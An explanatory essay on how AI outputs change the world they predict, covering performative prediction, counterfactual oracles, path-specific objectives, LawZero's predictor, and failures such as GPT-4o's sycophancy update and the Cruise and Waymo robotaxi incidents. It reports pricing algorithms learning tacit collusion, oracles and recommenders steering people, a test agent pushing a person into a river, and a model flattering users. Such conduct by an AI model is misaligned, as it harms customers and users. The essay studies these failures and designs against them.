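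Because the workers' behaviour is not fixed, the simulation avoids the simplest version of the Lucas critique. However, according to the survey, the ranking of tax policies depends on people responding only through the actions included in the model. If the simulated workers cannot emigrate or hide income, for example, they cannot learn to do so in training. A companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), acknowledges that the simulation leaves out many aspects of the real world and does not endorse the resulting policies for actual use.

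### Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

An AI system's environment may include other AI systems that are also optimising. Suppose two petrol stations each use an algorithm to set their profit margin per litre. If the first station's margin is p and its rival's is r, the first station sells 12 − 2p + r units and earns p(12 − 2p + r).

An algorithm that treats the rival's margin as fixed would choose p = (12 + r)/4. If both stations do this repeatedly, they settle at a margin of 4 and earn 32 each. At a margin of 6, they would earn 36 each. Either station could then earn 40.5 for one round by cutting its margin to 4.5. But if the rival responds by charging 4 for the next two rounds, the first station can earn at most 32 in each, so it loses at least 8 after gaining only 4.5. Algorithms that learn from experience can discover that such price cuts reduce their total profit.

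In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing algorithms in simulated markets can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. If one algorithm cut its price, the others temporarily cut theirs, then gradually returned to the higher price.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found evidence of a similar effect at German petrol stations. Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only where they had local competitors. Where just two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing, so the evidence is less direct than in a simulation.

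Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on language models can also reach high prices, and that small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected prices.

Certifying each station's pricing algorithm separately could easily miss harm to customers. Each algorithm might be correctly proved never to exceed a legal price limit or exchange messages with a competitor. But the harm comes from how the algorithms respond to each other, which neither proof covers if each world model takes the other station's prices as given.

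### Navigation apps and the size of a policy

Navigation apps also change the conditions they measure. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a town on a main road that always takes 20 minutes. A side street takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars an hour use it. An app detects that the side street is empty and predicts that drivers who switch will save 10 minutes each.

| Cars per hour that switch | Time on the side street | Actual saving per car | Total saving per hour |
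|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 minutes | 9.9 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 100 | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 900 minutes |
| 500 | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,500 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is almost exact for 10 cars and completely wrong for 1,000. Regular updates would not help, because the side street remains at least as fast as the main road until all 1,000 cars have switched. At that point no driver has gained anything, and the people who live on the side street have 1,000 extra cars an hour passing their homes. The total saving is greatest when only half the cars switch.

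A model that holds prices or congestion fixed is adequate when the policy affects a small enough share of the market. Heckman and colleagues point out that if the people undecided between college and work are too few to affect wages, their wage gain from a degree is the same whether wages are fixed or adjust. Such a model is also safer when supply can expand easily. For example, extra job seekers displace fewer people if employers respond by creating more jobs.

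The charging fleet does not meet the first condition, because its 500 cars use 3.5 MW of a 10 MW line. A company with 10 cars would use 0.07 MW and could reasonably ignore its effect on electricity prices. But 50 such companies would use 3.5 MW between them. If each company's world model treated the other 49 as fixed, all 50 schedules could pass verification even though their combined effect was as large as the original fleet's. Whoever issues the certificates would need to keep track of the companies' total power use.

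### Randomising whole markets

Engineers could use the French design to measure how a neighbourhood responds to certified charging schedules. They might choose 100 similar power lines, randomly vary the share of electric cars on each line that follow such a schedule, from none to all, and compare the load from the other households. This would estimate k, the extra load from those households in the earlier feedback calculation.

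The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know in advance how the schedules cause an effect. Whether they lead to a cheap rate, a distracted operator or something no engineer has thought of, the load on the lines with more scheduled cars will differ from the load on the others. The experiment can show that the world model is missing something even if it doesn't show what. But it can do this only for outcomes that somebody measures and effects that appear before the experiment ends.

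Experiments on whole markets also need to be very large. The French researchers received more than 21,000 survey responses but could not tell whether displacement increased with the share of job seekers who received an offer. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 per cent of young job seekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25 to 75 per cent changed the treated share of all young job seekers by less than 10 percentage points.

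The researchers must also draw the market's boundaries correctly. In *Job Placement and Displacement*, their slides on the French experiment, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) ask whether they had the right labour market, since young graduates compete for jobs with people outside the study. Electricity prices could cause a more serious problem. If the supplier sets a single national rate, the schedules on some lines could make electricity cheaper at midnight on all of them. Demand would then rise equally on the lines with and without scheduled cars, and the comparison would show no effect.

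## Predictions and messages that change what they describe

Households responded to the charging schedule only through the price of electricity. A message affects people more directly, because they read it and act on it. If the message is a prediction, their actions can change the outcome it describes. Machine-learning researchers call this **performative prediction**.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy reliably, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a published prediction can still come true, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose an outcome y between 0 and 1 depends on the published prediction ŷ through a response function, y = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, its graph must meet the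 line y = ŷ somewhere, and a prediction at that point comes true even after publication.

### A forecast that doubles withdrawals

Suppose a bank's customers withdraw 10 million euros on an average day. A website starts publishing forecasts of these withdrawals, and a high forecast makes customers worry that the bank will run out of cash. Each million in the forecast adds half a million to withdrawals, so a forecast of p million leads to average withdrawals of 10 + p/2 million.

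The website's first forecast, based on old records, is 10. After that, it retrains on the latest data each month.

| Month | Published forecast | Average withdrawals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With retraining, the forecast settles at 20, the only value that equals the average it produces. The forecasts are accurate from then on, and the latest records show no sign of a problem, even though the forecasts have doubled withdrawals.

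If the bank keeps 18 million euros in cash, a forecast that empties the bank could still satisfy a specification that requires only accuracy. Engineers who included the customers' response in their world model could calculate that average withdrawals stay within 18 million only if the forecast is 16 million or less. The only accurate forecast is 20 million, so to stay within that limit the website has to publish a number that is too low or publish nothing.

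People can also react in the opposite direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers navigation apps like the one that sent drivers down the side street, because a recommended route slows down as drivers switch to it. Suppose a road attracts 1,000 − p cars an hour when the app forecasts p. A forecast of 500 would be accurate. But if the app first forecasts 1,000 and then retrains on the latest data each time, its forecasts alternate between 1,000 and 0 and are always wrong.

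### Stable and optimal models

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues extended this analysis to machine-learning models that make individual predictions for many people. Their main addition is the **distribution map** D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every θ.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D, where lower is better. Two definitions follow.

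- A model θ* is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)). It is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), so that each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ as the model changes, so there is only one best model for any given data. A shift in the data can change the slope of the loss by at most β times the size of the shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance from 20 halves every month.

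Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one. The data consist of a single number z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the condition for convergence holds. If θ can range from −10 to 10 and starts at 10, retraining goes as follows.

| Model θ | Loss expected from the latest data | Loss after deployment |
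|---|---|---|
| 10 | | −25 |
| 7.5 | −28.1 | −14.1 |
| 5.6 | −15.8 | −7.9 |
| Eventually 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each new model looks better than the old one on the latest data but performs worse once it is in use. An engineer who compared models only on existing data would have replaced the starting model, even though it was optimal.

Accuracy is easier to achieve than Morgenstern thought. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning, for example, that events given a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. This holds even if outcomes respond to the predictions in abrupt jumps, provided the algorithm can randomise its predictions and the outcomes are bounded. But Perdomo also proves that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible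 squared error.

Suppose pupils and teachers take exam predictions so seriously that each pupil's chance of passing becomes the predicted chance. If a model predicts 50 per cent for everyone, half the pupils pass. The predictions are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling pupils apart, and their average squared error is 0.25. If the model predicts 100 per cent for everyone, they all pass and the error is zero. The error is also zero if the model predicts 0 per cent for everyone, because they all fail.

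A model can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the pupils' success to their failure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which is fitting the data as they are. Repeated retraining is not deliberate steering, because each round treats the latest data as fixed, but it still doubled the bank's withdrawals. Several designs are meant to keep a more capable system from gaining anything by steering.

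### An oracle that scores points only when nobody reads its answer

An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. If its reward depends on whether its answers come true, it may choose answers that make themselves true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to prevent this.

After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure". Nobody then sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it was. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. With F as the quantity to predict, o as the answer and E as the erasure, the reward is

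I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o)

I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the answer is the true expected value. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. Influencing readers cannot increase its reward, which is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

Readers still react to the published answers. In the bank example, the oracle would always answer 10 million, and publishing that answer would lead to withdrawals of 15 million. The answer would be wrong by 5 million, but the bank could pay. It could not pay the 20 million that customers would withdraw if the oracle published the accurate forecast of 20 million.

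Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 when a prediction of 6 was published. To be accurate, the published prediction would have had to be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle therefore raised profits by 30 per cent, while an accurate forecaster would have raised them by 75 per cent.

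Counterfactual oracles suit warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can predict an accident that would happen if nobody read the warning. If readers then prevent the accident, the oracle's reward doesn't fall, whereas an oracle rewarded for predicting the real outcome would lose reward for the same warning.

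This method has considerable practical limits. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even if the answer were erased. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

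### Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

A **causal influence diagram** is a graph of a decision problem. It contains decisions, the quantities that the AI system tries to maximise (utilities) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, a recommendation system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions:

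posts → opinions → clicks

An AI system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can increase its utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from there to the utility. In this example, the system could gain clicks by making users' opinions more extreme and therefore easier to cater for.

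In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the incentive by changing how they score actions. Designers first mark variables such as opinions as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify which values would be good for them and that deliberate influence could easily do harm. Training then scores each action as if the delicate variables had developed as they would under a default action, such as showing random posts. The system gets credit for clicks that come from matching a user's existing opinions, but none for clicks gained by changing them.

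In one test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets the reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the short route, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

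Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove.

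In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) calls the remaining problem an "impact incentive", which covers any tendency to influence a variable, even as a side effect that brings the system no benefit. Omitted variables add a further difficulty because designers cannot mark a variable as delicate or cut its path if it is not in their diagram.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

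LawZero, a research organisation, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument for its central component, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data record most text as claims by particular sources, so the predictor learns that a source made a claim without having to treat the claim as true.

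The training is "consequence-invariant". It uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after deployment can reward a predictor or influence which version the developers choose. Later events can enter the dataset for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations. This removes the training signal that could lead a predictor to steer events. The counterfactual oracle also learns from real outcomes, but only from those that its answers could not have influenced.

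The predictor can still take the effects of its answers into account. Training includes questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you answered q?" for several values of q. A separate program then uses criteria that people can audit to choose an answer that would be consistent with its own effects. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

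If the system answered them accurately for the bank, it would find that only a forecast of 20 is consistent. A predictor that does not aim for any particular outcome could thus lead to the same doubled withdrawals as naive retraining. Protection has to come from a separate part of the design, a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the estimated risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of giving no answer. The guardrail would work here if the specified harm included a bank failure and the predictor accurately modeled how customers react.

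Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The argument that both are small is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which training does not reward.

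That is a reasonable argument against a predictor that develops hidden goals. It applies much less to omitted paths, because a single honest answer can affect the world through a variable the model leaves out. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as interactions between several predictors. Their guarantee is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the dataset, and they leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

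### AI answers and the websites they draw on

The bank's customers reacted to the forecast's content, but AI answers can also have an effect by being useful. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot doesn't need to ask the question on a public website, so later visitors cannot find the answer there.

Suppose a site for programmers receives 1,000 new questions a week, and a chatbot starts to give correct answers to 400 of the people who would have asked them. The site then receives only 600. The 400 people save time, but nobody else can read the answers they got. Wrong answers would do the site less damage, because people would have a reason to return to it.

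A fall in questions after the chatbot's release would not prove that the chatbot caused it, since programmers might have moved to another site for other reasons. Researchers could compare the site with similar ones whose users had no access to the chatbot. They could also check which kinds of questions people had stopped asking, because later visitors lose little if these are beginners' questions the site has already answered many times.

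Search engines that answer questions directly can reduce visits to websites in the same way. Suppose people click on a result after 16 per cent of ordinary searches, but after 8 per cent of searches that produce an AI summary. If a quarter of all searches produce a summary, the overall rate falls to 14 per cent, and websites lose an eighth of their visits from search. This calculation assumes the summaries cause the whole difference. If the search engine mainly shows summaries for questions with short answers, people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

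If a volunteer-written encyclopaedia gets its new volunteers from among its readers, a lasting fall in readers would eventually leave fewer people to correct and update the articles that the summaries draw on.

A verifier that checked each answer's accuracy would not detect any of this, because the effect depends on how many people stop visiting or contributing. The damage to future answers is harder to estimate. Fewer public posts leave AI systems with less to learn from, especially about new software that older posts do not cover. But a system that can read documentation and test code may rely less on those posts, although people without access to such a system would still need them.

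## Deployed systems that met their targets and harmed something unmeasured

A risk score for US patients, an update to ChatGPT and two fleets of driverless taxis all did largely what their developers had specified but still caused harm. Their developers relied on tests, statistics and user feedback rather than formal proofs, so these cases are not evidence of how well proofs work. They are relevant because a verified output also meets a written target, and can cause harm in the same way if that target leaves something out.

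### A health-risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

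The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted the cost of a patient's care. It met that target, as Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for health because sicker patients usually cost more.

The omitted variable was access to care. A person who struggles to see a doctor costs less than an equally ill person who sees one regularly. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

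| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, as one would expect if they had trouble getting routine care.

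The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

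The false assumption in W was that the patients who will cost the most are the ones who most need help. Even with a correct proof that the score predicted cost to within some margin, the same patients would have missed out.

Outside researchers noticed the bias. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, but the researchers could see this one's inputs and predictions, as well as what later happened to the patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86 per cent.

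That repair needed data on illness, which the hospital already had. When nobody can measure the missing variable, *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) suggests assuming different strengths for the variable's effect and checking how much the model's conclusions change.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

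OpenAI trains such models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

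The tests didn't measure how agreeable answers affect people over time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating records only what a user thinks at that moment. Somebody who has quarrelled with a friend might give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side, act on it, and regret it a week later, but the answer would still count as a success.

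The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time could therefore have missed the problem, much as separate certificates for two pricing algorithms could miss how the algorithms respond to each other.

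The size of the harm is much less certain than in the other cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas, but OpenAI did not estimate how many people acted on its answers. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so some users had the update for about five days.

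Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Managers weighed this against good test results and chose to launch. OpenAI has since called that the wrong decision. It says it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also plans an optional early testing phase, and it accepts that its evaluations will not catch everything.

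### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and ran over her before it stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

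Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic for safety, and in others it would stay where it was. In this crash, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

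Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The engineering report found no hardware or software fault, meaning that every part worked as its designers intended. The pedestrian's body was in the way, which made one of the car's wheels spin. The software detected a problem with the car's movement and stopped the car before it finished the manoeuvre. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

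The omitted variable was the pedestrian's position after the crash. The software last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's body then blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Cruise's software in effect treated a side impact as equivalent to having nobody under the car, an error similar to the one at Warsaw, where the aircraft's systems treated compressed shock absorbers as equivalent to being on the ground.

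The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum. Engineers could precisely specify how to leave the traffic lane and stop without including any symbol for a person under the car.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff before pulling over. They connected within five seconds, while the car was still moving. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to clear the road quickly, because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in several well-publicised incidents. The decision to pull over accounts only for the dragging, and Koopman also identifies mistakes before the impact. If the car had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, it would not have hit her.

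The remote staff saw and heard what happened, but a bystander made the emergency call. Cruise's crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. After California suspended its permits, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

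### Robotaxis that waited for help during a power cut

Two years after Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, cars from a rival company, Waymo, failed to move when they needed to.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car whose software is uncertain can ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer.

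This worked well for most individual crossings. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote workers rose far above normal. The workers took longer to reply, and some cars remained stopped at intersections.

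The rule omitted how many other cars had requests open at the same time. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 24 arrive each minute, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait six minutes.

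Stanford CIS noted that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, and that this may be difficult to sort out if the company's approach treats each car as independent. A proof that no car ever crosses a junction while its software is uncertain could have remained valid for every car all evening, even while some blocked others.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, so the total overstates the effect of the rule.

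The clearest harm was to the emergency services. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. Another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

City dispatchers had trouble reporting the problem to Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm they called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

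Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The rule relied on remote workers answering promptly. That environment assumption was reasonable for a small fleet and held in smaller power cuts, but by December 2025 the fleet could generate enough requests to make it false.

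These repairs deal with power cuts. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, the company paused its service there again because cars were stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The omitted causes differed, but all three left cars stationary in the road. A specification that limited how long a car may block a lane would apply to every cause, but engineers would still need a world model that includes power cuts, flat batteries and floods to prove that a car meets it.

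### Which variables people already knew about

| System | What the target left out | Did anybody know it could matter? | Could the developers have measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Access to care | Yes, unequal access to care was no secret | Indirectly, by comparing scores with recorded illnesses |
| GPT-4o update | How agreeable answers affect people over time | Yes, OpenAI had discussed sycophancy | Partly, since sycophancy is easier to test for than its lasting effects |
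| Cruise | A person under the car | In part, since the car stayed still after some collisions | With difficulty, since the car's body blocked some of its sensors |
| Waymo | How many cars ask for help at once | Yes, Waymo knew that cars depended on remote staff | Easily, by counting requests |

The GPT-4o update comes closest to a case of developers ignoring a variable they knew about. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and testers had raised a related concern. But OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to compare with the favourable ratings, and it went with the ratings.

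The designers of the health score may never have compared cost with illness for different groups of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say that this kind of bias can arise from reasonable choices. The comparison required no new data, so this variable was known and not especially hard to measure.

Waymo had some warning that its staff could not always keep up in an emergency. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called its hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. However, this incident involved the hotline, not the cars' own requests.

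The pedestrian's position in the Cruise collision is the best example of a variable that was hard to measure. Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" to describe the demands of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. But the software could have kept the car still whenever it lost track of someone nearby, without knowing exactly where that person was. A proof that treated the person's position as nondeterministic would require the same caution.

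Only the GPT-4o update involved an optimiser acting directly on the neglected quantity, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Training rewarded answers that people liked, and people often like answers that agree with them. The robotaxis were following rules that had worked in ordinary conditions, and those rules did not reward dragging a pedestrian or delaying an ambulance. Limiting how hard a system optimises might have helped OpenAI but would have done little for Cruise or Waymo.

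None of the four variables was completely unknown. But people can document a case like these only after identifying what went wrong, so these cases are not evidence that unknown variables rarely matter. If a system does harm through a variable nobody has thought of, people may not connect the harm with the system.

People also noticed the harm sooner when it was visible. Firefighters could see a car blocking the street, but a patient who is never offered extra care has no reason to suspect an algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings in 2019, using data from 2013 to 2015.

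### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

These four cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of systems, or by how much people use them, and there is no register of systems that met their targets and harmed nothing else. Four failures would be a rate of 10 per cent among 40 similar systems, but 0.01 per cent among 40,000.

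The city and Waymo recorded different numbers of failures on the day of the power cut. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, while Waymo logged 1,593 stops. The city's figure comes mainly from telephone calls and staff reports, and its transport controllers mentioned more problems than they had time to write down. Waymo at first refused to disclose its figure, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number three weeks later but did not tell the city where the stops occurred or how long each lasted.

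SFCTA's account of a public hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals (23 per cent) does not give a meaningful rate, because many of the stops happened for other reasons.

A list of harmful systems also leaves out plans that people stopped in time. K-12 Dive reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with Boston's public schools on new start times, but the district shelved the changes. One of the researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, said it is hard for parents to see the big picture when a change affects their own children badly. Boston would not appear on the list because any harm the new times might have done never happened.

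Other losses stay hidden until somebody runs an experiment. Many shops change their employees' hours from week to week because managers assume that this saves money. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) tested more stable and predictable schedules in a nine-month randomised experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores. Productivity rose by 5.1 per cent, which Soon's *Does better scheduling actually pay?* breaks down into 3.3 per cent more sales and 1.8 per cent fewer hours of labour. Because the new schedules also used less labour, the old ones are not an example of meeting a target at the expense of something else. But without the experiment, the stores would have had no reason to record the lost sales as a failure.

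Cruise did publish a rate, estimating from its driving records and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the same fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of its 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean anything from one such collision every two years to about five a year. The estimate covers one fault in one system, and Cruise produced it only after its engineers had learned from the accident what to look for.

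Among 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, NHTSA found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. These figures indicate how often a reported conflict ended in a collision, but not how often a car made things worse by pulling over after a collision.

To estimate how often systems do harm through omitted variables, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing their effects. They might draw 200 at random from a complete list of deployed systems and examine each for the same set of effects, including those on people who never use the system. The result would still be a lower limit, because they could count only the kinds of harm they had thought to measure.

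## Limiting what an output can influence with information-flow rules

Information-flow rules limit how far one party can influence another, whatever route the influence takes. They work even when nobody knows which variable matters, whereas a hospital has to know that access to care matters before it can correct a health score for it. Security researchers developed these rules to keep secrets inside computers, but they can also limit how far an AI system influences the people and machines that receive its outputs.

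### Why noninterference compares two runs

**Noninterference** is the property that changing one party's inputs changes nothing another party can observe. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computers that several groups of users share. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, explains the definition. Take any sequence of commands w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with another group if, for every w,

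view(w) = view(purge(w))

where view(w) is what the other group can observe after the commands in w. Lecture slides by Chong trace the idea to Cohen (1976), who compared two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in the part under test.

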